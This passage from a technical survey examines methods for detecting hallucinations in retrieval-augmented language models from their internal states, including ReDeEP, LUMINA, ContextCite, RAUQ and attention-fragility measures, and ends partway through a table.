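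### ReDeEP's two scores

A head can attend to a passage without the model using it, and the lookback ratio doesn't measure reliance on memory. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the use of both the document and memory. They assume that the retrieved document is correct and relevant, so they count any departure from it as an error.

Their *external context score* represents use of the document. For one head and one token of the answer, they compute it as follows:

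1. Select the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most attention.
2. Average the last-layer vectors of those tokens. Call the result e.
3. Take the cosine similarity between e and x, the last-layer vector at the current position:

E = (e·x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is high when the text the model generates is close in meaning to the text the head attended to. A head that attends to the right sentence still gets a low score if the answer differs in meaning from that sentence.

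The *parametric knowledge score* represents use of memory. It relies on the view that MLP layers hold stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before an MLP layer adds its output and again just after, which gives two distributions over the next token, p and q. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

P = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

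If the layer changes nothing, P is zero. If the layer moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, P is about 0.10.

This score measures how much the layer changes the prediction, but not why. If attention copied "Seattle" from the document and an MLP layer then raised the word's probability, that increase would count as memory. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies that may not be exact.

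ReDeEP averages the scores over the answer and combines them in a regression:

risk = α·(sum of P over selected MLP layers) − β·(sum of E over selected heads)

The selected heads are *copying heads*, whose weight matrices tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. The selected MLP layers are those whose scores correlate most with hallucination.

A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the document chunk that receives the most attention, then measures how similar the two are with a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. The external score therefore uses the inspected model only to choose the document chunk.

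### Information attended to and then lost

Sun and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people marked the hallucinations. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average external score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. They conclude that the model uses the document less when it hallucinates.

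The heads may agree so much simply because every head's score compares the attended tokens with the same answer vector x. If an answer drifts away from the document's content, the score will fall for nearly all heads, wherever they attend. The result shows that hallucinated responses resemble the document less, which is useful for detection but gives little information about individual heads. The gap did tend to be larger in copying heads, though, with a correlation of 0.41.

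The parametric score was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in later layers, but relatively low for truthful responses that the model could also produce without the document. A measure of reliance on memory might well be high in those cases, since the model has the answer stored. Sun and colleagues take the result as further evidence that too much stored knowledge causes errors. The result would fit equally well if late MLP layers do more when a response is hard to produce.

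To test for causes, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five MLP layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. This shows that these components matter for producing the right text, but not that they cause hallucinations, because damaging a model can make a correct answer less likely without making any particular false one likely. Better evidence comes from a gentler intervention, in which they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected MLP layers when the risk score was high. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

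They also asked whether the heads had missed the relevant part of the document or the model had lost the information afterwards. For hallucinated responses, they found the span of the document that received the most attention and had GPT-4o judge whether it contained the information that the response contradicted. It did in 77.5% of cases. In the other 22.5%, the heads had attended to the wrong place. If this is right, most of these errors resemble the extraction hallucinations of earlier sections, where the model had access to the information it needed and still wrote something else. The estimate depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and it applies better to contradictions than to unsupported additions, since the document may contain no span relevant to an addition.

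The finding limits any detector that uses only attention, because a model can attend to the right span and still give a false answer. Lookback Lens can still work, since its ratios reflect how a head divides its attention and not only which span gets the most.

### ReDeEP as a detector

The table shows the AUROCs that Sun and colleagues report on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second collection with accurate documents. The last column gives the best of the other methods they tested, which differs from row to row.

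| | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The lead over the best alternative is small on RAGTruth. It's larger on Dolly, but only for the chunk version, which uses the outside embedding model. Some of the comparisons also look unreliable. The reported figures for perplexity and two other uncertainty measures are identical to four decimal places for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, which suggests a copying error.

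Most of the token version's success comes from the external score. On RAGTruth, that score alone reached 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73 for the three models, and adding the parametric score raised these figures by only 0.01 to 0.02. In the chunk version, the parametric score added 0.04 to 0.10.

ReDeEP also needs a lot of tuning. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads (from 1 to 11), the number of MLP layers (from 1 to 30) and the weight β (from 0.1 to 1.8) separately for each model and dataset, and for the token and chunk versions of the method. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the token version uses 30 of the model's 32 MLP layers and the chunk version uses five. If both versions had located the layers that add information from memory, they should use more similar numbers of layers.

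### LUMINA: changing the document

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object to this tuning and point out that Sun and colleagues never checked whether their scores measure use of the two sources. The LUMINA method doesn't require choosing heads or layers.

To measure use of the document, LUMINA runs the model twice over the same question and answer, once with the retrieved document and once with a random one. If the model relies on the document, its predictions for the next token should change. The method measures the change by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions that takes the similarity of tokens into account. With the default settings, the formula simplifies to

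E = ½ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

Here P and Q are the next-token distributions with the retrieved and the random document. Each μ is the average of all the tokens' embedding vectors, scaled to length 1 and weighted by their probability. Because similar words have similar embeddings, a switch from "car" to "automobile" hardly counts, as intended. But a switch from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" may not count for much either, although it could make the answer false.

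To measure use of memory, LUMINA tracks how late in the network the prediction takes shape:

R = Σ ℓ·(1 − min(p_ℓ/p, 1)) / Σ (ℓ/H_ℓ)

The sums run over all layers except the last. Here p is the final probability of the model's top token, p_ℓ is the probability the logit lens gives that token at layer ℓ, and H_ℓ is the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at that layer. If layer 20 gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the final probability is 0.8, that layer adds 20 × 0.75 = 15 to the numerator. R is high when the prediction forms late and the layers before that have high entropy. The risk score is half of R minus half of E, averaged over the answer's tokens. Users can change this weighting, but Yeh and colleagues used the same one for every model and collection.

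They then made four predictions that should hold if the scores measure what they are meant to. The external score should be higher with a document than without one, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The memory score should be higher without a document than with one, and higher for descriptions of data than for summaries. All four predictions held in four models, with p < 0.001. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be statistically significant. For two of the models, the difference between summaries and answers had a t-statistic of about 6. If the groups were similar in size, the difference was roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation. Adding or removing a document had much larger effects.

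R could pass these tests without measuring memory in particular. Removing the document also makes a question harder, and a harder question might delay the prediction for reasons unrelated to recall.

The table compares LUMINA's AUROCs with those of length-normalised entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is over several sampled answers. HalluRAG is a collection of questions with documents and does not include answers from Llama-3-8B.

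| | RAGTruth, LUMINA | RAGTruth, entropy | HalluRAG, LUMINA | HalluRAG, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

LUMINA is better in every case, though in two by only about 0.01. Yeh and colleagues also tested it with imperfect documents, by deleting up to 30% of the sentences in the retrieved document and adding up to 30% of its sentences to the random document. LUMINA's results hardly changed for three models, but its average precision fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B.

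### Judging another model's answers

The scores can come from a model that didn't write the answer. Yeh and colleagues had Llama-2-7B process answers written by GPT-4 and other models, and detection worked about as well as it did on Llama's own answers. This is useful because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of commercial models.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *InterpDetect*. They computed ReDeEP's chunk-level scores for every attention head and MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which gave 476 scores for each sentence of an answer. They used all the heads because, unlike Sun and colleagues, they found no link between the external scores and copying heads. They trained a classifier on these scores and applied it to answers to questions about companies' financial reports, counting an answer as hallucinated if the classifier flagged any sentence.

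On answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier reached an F1 score of 75.4%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged.) GPT-5 reached 76.9% when asked directly whether the same answers were faithful to the document. Qwen3-0.6B reached only 44.8% when asked the same question, so its internal scores were much better at detecting hallucinations than its direct judgments.

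Detectors with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. The reported percentages correspond to 83 hallucinated answers, of which InterpDetect caught 78 and GPT-5 caught 55. InterpDetect raised 46 false alarms, compared with five for GPT-5. InterpDetect might therefore serve as a first filter, but people would have to recheck many good answers. The labels came from automatic judges, and Tan and colleagues dropped the cases in which neither of two judges agreed with the first labelling. That probably removed many of the hardest answers.

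The states of Qwen3-0.6B contain no record of how GPT-4.1 mini arrived at its answer, so scores computed from them can only reflect how well the answer fits the document when Qwen3-0.6B processes the two together. That may be enough for detecting unsupported claims, but it can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini took its answer from the document or from memory. The success of scoring with a second model also suggests that when a model judges its own answers, much of the signal may reflect how well the answer fits the document rather than where it came from.

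### A probe for the source of an answer

All these detectors were trained or tested on labels for whether the document supports an answer. To study an answer's source directly, researchers need answers whose source they already know. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes a way to create such answers without making the document contradict the model's memory.

The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that a correct completion had to come from memory; if it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the completion had to come from the passage. In both cases, the prompt ended with a phrase such as "The river is called". This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with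 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A linear probe on a weighted average of all layers distinguished the two sources with an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that used only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the wording gave only limited information about the source.

By design, though, two other things differ between the groups. The name is present in one and absent from the other, and the model knows the fact in one and not in the other. The probe could have learned either of these instead of the source. Three further tests address this:

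- The researchers paired questions that a model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't treat every document as the source.
- They placed the right answer in a passage about something else. Accuracy fell to 0.72, so the mere presence of the answer's words misled the probe fairly often.
- They gave the model a passage with the answer to a question it could also answer from memory. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage.

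The last result shows that the probe doesn't just detect stored facts. The researchers also take it to mean that models prefer the document when either source could supply the answer. This is less certain because nobody knows which source the model actually used in these cases, and the preceding test shows that the probe can be swayed towards choosing the document when the answer appears in the prompt. The true share of answers drawn from the document might be considerably lower.

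The same concern applies to the probe's transfer to other collections. It was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two sets of questions, but every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer and none in the other did. Prompts that contradict the model's memory are a harder test, because the model could answer from either the prompt or its memory. The probe did better than an earlier one on these prompts, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76.

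### When the document repeats what the model knows

Retrieved documents often contain facts that the model also learned in training. In those cases, the wording of an answer doesn't show whether it came from the document or from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal states with and without the document. This comparison can detect traces of earlier exposure to the text, but it doesn't show which of the two sources a particular answer came from.

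A more direct approach is to remove parts of the document and see how the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this *context attribution* and distinguish sentences that caused an answer from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, that sentence caused the claim without supporting it. A removal test should find such a sentence even though an ordinary citation would miss it.

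Testing every combination of sentences would take far too many runs. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

log(f/(1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

f is the probability of the answer, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. If b = −2 and only two sentences matter, with weights of 3 and 2, the answer has a probability of about 0.95 with both, 0.50 without the first and 0.12 without either. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

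If no sentence gets a substantial weight, Cohen-Wang and colleagues would infer that the answer came from the model's memory. In the formula, b alone is then high enough to make the answer likely. This inference is unreliable when the document and the model's memory both contain the fact. If a model has memorized that Paris is the capital of France, it will still answer "Paris" after the experimenter deletes the sentence that states this. The sentence then gets a score near zero even if the model used it in the original run. Similarly, two sentences that repeat the same fact can hide each other's influence.

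Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured the problem by controlling what the model knows. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of texts about computer security. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a document from three passages the model had trained on and three from a collection it hadn't. They applied ContextCite and three other attribution methods before and after fine-tuning.

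Fine-tuning substantially changed the rankings of the passages. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale that gives most weight to the top places, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label passages as known or new, roughly by assuming that the model already knows a relevant passage if removing it makes little difference. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50.

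Whether the changed rankings are a failure depends on what the scores are for. If a model no longer needs a passage after fine-tuning, removing the passage has less effect, and a lower score correctly measures that effect. Trinh and colleagues want to measure something different, which is whether the passage's *knowledge* contributes. Their labels also record whether the model was trained on a passage, not which source it used for a given answer. But they are right that discarding low-scoring passages is risky in practice. In one of their examples, a passage correctly states that df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The model has already learned this, so the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would lose the evidence for the answer.

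More precise estimates wouldn't help, because even the exact effect of removing a sentence would be near zero if the model can produce the fact without it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that methods such as ContextCite come with no guarantee of accuracy. They prove that, for models that satisfy a certain smoothness condition, the number of runs needed to estimate the effect of removing each token doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. This limits the computation needed, but doesn't help detect when the model relies on memory.

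LUMINA's external score has the same weakness, since it measures how much the model's predictions change when a different document replaces the retrieved one. For a well-known fact, the predictions would barely change, and the low score would raise the estimated risk of hallucination even though the answer is true and supported. This matters less for summaries of recent news, where the model can't supply the content from memory.

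### A known source and a false answer

Identifying the source of an answer, even perfectly, doesn't establish whether the answer is true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) stresses that faithfulness to a document isn't the same as truth. For example, pandas 2 removed df.append(), so a model that faithfully repeats the old documentation gives a wrong answer to someone using that version. A model that ignores the document and recalls the change gives the right answer. ReDeEP and LUMINA would tend to rate the answer from memory as riskier, because they assume the document is correct.

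Knowing which source a model used gives some help in predicting errors. In the experiments with the Wikipedia-trained probe, errors increased by up to about 70% when the passage was irrelevant but the probe indicated that the model had answered from it. They increased by about 30% when the model needed the passage but the probe indicated that it had answered from memory. Models still made many errors when they used the appropriate source, because they can misread a correct passage or recall a fact wrongly.

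In some settings, an answer's source matters more than its plausibility. Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds for bereavement fares. Only the airline's own policy determined what refund the customer was entitled to, so an answer from the model's memory would have needed checking, however plausible it seemed. If the answer came from a policy document, staff would need to check the document instead.

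Detectors trained on documents don't carry over well to questions without them. *RAGognizer* (2026) compared several detectors with and without a document. Most did well when the document agreed with the model's memory, but all became much worse when there was no document. RAGognizer, trained only on errors relative to a document, came second in the test without one, with an AUROC of 0.69, so some of what it learned evidently applies to failures of recall. Still, a score that works for summaries may not work for factual questions.

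## Turning internal signals into an uncertainty estimate

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs a probability that it is right or a rule for when the system should decline to answer.

### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

A probability estimate is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator groups answers by their estimated probability of being right, then compares the average estimate in each group with the share that turned out right:

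ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share right in group b − average estimate in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector has given estimates for 100 answers:

| Estimate | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The AUROC is about 0.67, counting ties as half. Replacing the three estimates with 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40 would lower the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC unchanged. Giving all 100 answers an estimate of 0.66, the overall share that were right, would also lower the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the estimates would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

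A probe can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Gemma 2 9B got 91% of one set of school science questions right, and the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) on them was only 0.035, but a probe that always output 0.91 would have been at least as well calibrated. The trained probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was only 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

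### Thresholds and abstention

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold for answering can be calculated from how much harm a wrong answer does and how much good a right one does. If the harm is four times the good, answering does more good than harm on average only when the probability p of being right satisfies p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.8. Applied to the uncorrected estimates in the table, this rule would accept the 40 answers with an estimate of 0.95. Only 80% of those are right, so the harm from the wrong answers would cancel out the good from the right ones.

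A score that isn't a probability can still support abstention if someone has labeled answers on which to choose the threshold. In the example, declining the 20 riskiest answers raises accuracy from 66% to 72.5%. Declining the middle group as well raises it to 80%, but leaves 60 questions unanswered. A *rejection curve* plots the quality of the remaining answers against the share declined, and the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) summarises it:

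PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one. Like AUROC, it provides no evidence of calibration.

A threshold can appear to work because it separates kinds of question. *The Map of Misbelief* chose a threshold for Mistral-7B by balancing the detection rates for right and wrong answers across all its datasets combined. Questions about nonexistent things got high risk scores, questions that a supplied passage could answer got low ones, and questions that the passage couldn't answer fell in between. The model answered this last kind anyway, usually wrongly, so abstaining on high scores would have prevented some errors. But the scores were much less informative when only questions with passages were compared. A company whose users ask one kind of question would get less from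 the threshold than the combined results suggest.

### Uncertainty and recall in the same parts of the network

One way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 13B how confident it was in its answers to quiz questions. Its stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct with 60% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome gave 59%, and a classifier that used the model's internal values gave 78%. With Llama 3 8B, though, asking did as well as the classifier.

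Teplica and colleagues asked whether such internal information comes from the components that recall the fact or from separate ones that assess the recall afterwards. They had each model answer each question 32 times, and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's vector at the end of the question. They then tested whether disturbing the model changed its answers and the probe's output together. They did this in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, on five collections of questions.

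For causal tracing, they replaced the subject's tokens with zeros and restored one internal vector at a time. If answers and uncertainty share the same components, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here m is the model's probability for the right answer and p is the probe's output. So if restoring a vector recovers 40% of the lost probability, it should also recover 40% of the probe's lost confidence. This prediction usually explained more than 60% of the variation in m, and it was better than chance in 403 of 414 cases, judged by shuffling the locations. The important vectors were again at the subject's tokens in earlier layers and at the last token in later ones.

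There were small mismatches between the probe's confidence and the probability of the right answer. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google".

Teplica and colleagues used zero-ablation, deleting the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. They predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. The prediction did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variation. When they deleted random sets of layers, the effects on accuracy and on the probe were also linked in all but one combination.

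The ablation result is weaker evidence for shared components than it may seem. The probe reads the same final vector that produces the answer, so a layer that contributes a lot to that vector will probably affect both the probe's estimate and the answer. Removing some early layers also damages the model's language in general, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge. The same test succeeded in 11 of 12 combinations with arithmetic problems, so the result isn't specific to recall. Causal tracing is better evidence because it disturbs only the information the model receives about the subject.

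The experiments justify looking for uncertainty along the recall path rather than in a separate module that computes it, but they don't show that a confident estimate can be trusted. For causal tracing, Teplica and colleagues left out questions where the right answer's probability was 5% or less, because there was almost nothing to recover. Many confident errors fall into this group, and the researchers suggest that in these cases the probe may follow the path to the model's wrong answer.

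### Copying from a document and the entropy it leaves

The entropy of the next-token distribution is a common uncertainty estimate that requires generating only one answer. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that it works poorly when the model answers from a document, because supported and unsupported answers have similar entropies. They traced this to two mechanisms with opposite effects.

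*Induction heads* are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a document mentions Marie Curie and the model has just written "Marie", an induction head attends to "Curie" and makes it more likely as the next word. Researchers find these heads by feeding the model a random sequence twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy.

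*Entropy neurons* are in the last MLP layer. They add a long vector to the residual stream that hardly favours any word over another. Before computing probabilities, the model divides the residual stream by its size, so this extra length shrinks the differences between the words' scores. Suppose three words have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. The top word then has a probability of 0.87 and the entropy is 0.44. If entropy neurons halve the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the top word's probability falls to 0.67 and the entropy rises to 0.83, although the words keep the same ranking.

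Kuleshova and colleagues tested both mechanisms by replacing components' outputs with their averages over other texts. They used correct answers to questions about passages, choosing those where the induction heads had been most active. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads raised entropy and lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those of five random heads did. It also tended to make the entropy neurons less active. Replacing the entropy neurons' outputs lowered entropy. Induction heads therefore lower entropy by supporting the answer, but they also excite neurons that raise it.

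Removing the induction heads raised entropy overall, so the lowering effect is stronger. Copying still makes a model look more certain, but less so than it would without the entropy neurons. This dampening may explain some of the false alarms, but summaries also have high entropy because they can continue in many acceptable ways. A more direct test would switch off the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then better separates supported from unsupported answers.

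The INTRYGUE score reduces entropy when the induction heads appear to be copying. Heads with nothing to copy tend to attend to an attention sink, so the method computes each head's *SinkRate*, the highest average attention that the answer's tokens give to any single token. A low rate suggests that the head is copying. The risk score is

risk = (combined SinkRate of the induction heads) × (combined entropy of the answer's tokens)

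Suppose a supported answer has an entropy of 2.0 and a SinkRate of 0.2, while an unsupported one has an entropy of 1.5 and a SinkRate of 0.8. Entropy alone ranks the supported answer as riskier. The gated score, which multiplies the two values, is 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 for the supported answer and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for the unsupported one, so it ranks the unsupported answer as riskier.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama-2-13B. For the three tasks with longer answers, the method combines the lowest SinkRate with the highest entropy, and the baseline uses the highest entropy alone. For short answers, both use averages instead.

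| | Entropy | INTRYGUE | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Short answers (CoQA) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Gating helps with the longer answers, though several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. It makes almost no difference on CoQA, where many answers are "yes" or "no", which the model can't copy from the passage.

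INTRYGUE takes about as long as computing entropy, because both signals come from the pass that generates the answer. It detects when a model makes weak use of the document, but not when the model lacks knowledge. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that an answer that copies a false statement gets a low risk score. An answer that copies the wrong name from an accurate document should also get a low score, since the induction heads are just as active. The score isn't a probability, and converting it to one would require labeled answers for calibration.

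### RAUQ: attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) developed a method that doesn't need to identify the subject or the document (*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*). They noticed that some attention heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token, but less so when the model makes a mistake. When asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, Llama-3.1 8B answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. In one late layer, a head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

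Their method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), selects the head in each layer that gives the most attention to the preceding token, on average over the answer. The confidence in the first token is its probability, and for each later token i it is

cᵢ = α·pᵢ + (1 − α)·aᵢ·cᵢ₋₁

where pᵢ is the token's probability and aᵢ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token. The layer's uncertainty is the average of −log cᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest value among the middle third of the layers.

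For example, if α is 0.2, the setting for models without chat training, and both pᵢ and the previous confidence are 0.9, then an attention of 0.8 gives a new confidence of 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76. If the attention drops to 0.2, the new confidence is about 0.32, although the token's probability hasn't changed. This lower value then becomes the previous confidence for the next token. The method is meant to account for cases where a model is confident in a word only because the word follows from an earlier mistake.

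RAUQ's confidence score isn't a probability. If every token had a probability of 1 and the attention were always 0.8, the score would still settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.56. Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluated RAUQ on how well it ranks answers by uncertainty and left better calibration to future work.

RAUQ had the best or second-best average PRR on questions, summaries and translations in each of the four main models, compared with 15 other methods. It added 0.3% to the time taken to generate an answer, whereas semantic entropy added about 450%. Training on labeled answers gave slightly better results on familiar tasks but much worse results on new ones. Most of the errors that RAUQ rated as safe were common misconceptions, which a model may repeat with high confidence.

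RAUQ responds to a lack of confidence from either source but doesn't distinguish between them. *The Map of Misbelief* tested it with passages that contradict themselves, where the correct response is to notice the conflict. For Qwen-2.5-7B, RAUQ's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.47 for semantic entropy. Replacing attention to the preceding token with attention to the input raised the AUROC only to 0.72, so most of the advantage on this test didn't come from measuring attention to the document. The researchers tuned α on the same benchmarks they used to report results.

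RAUQ did worse in Kuleshova and colleagues' tests of documents. For Llama-2-13B, its AUROC was 0.59 on long answers and 0.51 on news summaries, both slightly below entropy's.

### Attention divergence

A method from van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated each head's attention is, regardless of where it goes. If a head distributes its attention A over T tokens, its divergence from uniform attention is

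D = log T − H(A)

where H(A) is the entropy of the attention weights. With 100 tokens, D is zero for perfectly even attention, about 2.3 if the head divides its attention evenly among ten tokens, and about 4.6 if it attends to only one. The method averages D over the answer's tokens for every head and trains a logistic regression on the averages. It needs one pass through the model, but also labeled answers for training.

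Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on mathematical word problems. The ECE of its probabilities was low on TriviaQA, 0.04 to 0.06 on the word problems, and higher on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, where the experiment used only 216 examples. An ordinary probe on Llama-3.2-3B's internal vectors had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.85 versus 0.84) but a lower one on TruthfulQA (0.82 versus 0.91). The probe's figures come from another paper, so differences in setup may explain some of this.

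Van Dijk takes the fact that divergence was highest at names and numbers as evidence that the signal concentrates on factual content, but this evidence is weak. Names made up 73% of the 1% of words with the highest divergence (about 11 of about 15 words), but they also made up 67% of all 1,445 words in the analysis. The observation about numbers is based on five words.

High divergence doesn't have a fixed meaning. Extreme concentration of attention was more common in false answers than in true ones, even though one might expect an uncertain model to spread its attention widely. The useful heads also differed across datasets and models. Removing the 50 most influential heads and retraining didn't lower the AUROC on TriviaQA, which implies that many heads carry similar information.

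Divergence can't show whether the model lacks knowledge or fails to use a document, because a head that attends only to the start marker gets the same value as one that attends only to the subject or to a sentence in the document. Divergence also depends on text length. A head that divides its attention evenly among ten tokens has a D of 2.3 in a text of 100 tokens and 4.6 in a text of 1,000. Length didn't predict correctness on TriviaQA, but it could matter more when documents vary in length.

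### Attention-path fragility

The methods so far only observe attention. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, test whether an answer survives damage to it. After the model has answered, their method, ASMI (Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information), switches off each head in one layer with a probability of 15% and recomputes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It removes the heads' entire outputs, not individual links between tokens, and repeats this 40 times with different random selections. The disagreement between the runs is

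MI = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)

Suppose half of the damaged runs give "garden" a probability of 1 and the other half give "bedroom" the same. The average distribution has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and each run's entropy is zero, so MI is 0.69. If every run instead gives each word a probability of 0.5, the average distribution is the same but MI is zero. MI measures whether the prediction depends on particular heads rather than how spread out it is. The main version, Sem-ASMI, also gives less weight to disagreement between similar words such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

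Kim and colleagues predicted that fragility would reveal errors when the model has to use attention to get the answer from a passage, but not when it recalls the answer from memory. The table gives PRRs for Qwen3-4B. CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA supply a passage, but TriviaQA doesn't. The second version of RAUQ replaces the token's probability with an entropy-based term.

| | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
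|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| RAUQ | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| RAUQ with entropy | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Sem-ASMI | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The prediction held on TriviaQA, where Sem-ASMI ranked answers less well than the answer's own probability did. With passages, Sem-ASMI was clearly better on two of the three collections. On SQuAD, the two were statistically tied with the passages, and Sem-ASMI fell behind when Kim and colleagues removed them. The SQuAD comparison supports the predicted boundary more than the method, because Sem-ASMI did not beat the answer's probability in either condition.

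The comparison also raises doubts about what RAUQ measures. On CoQA, the entropy version did better than the standard one for all four models, and Kim and colleagues conclude that RAUQ's strength comes more from entropy than from attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues' own recommended settings for chat models also suggest this, since they use the entropy term and an α of 0.9, which leaves attention a weight of only 0.1.

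Fragility is most useful for answers that look safe. Kim and colleagues took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest probabilities and discarded either the more fragile half of them or the half with higher entropy:

| Errors among | BabiQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
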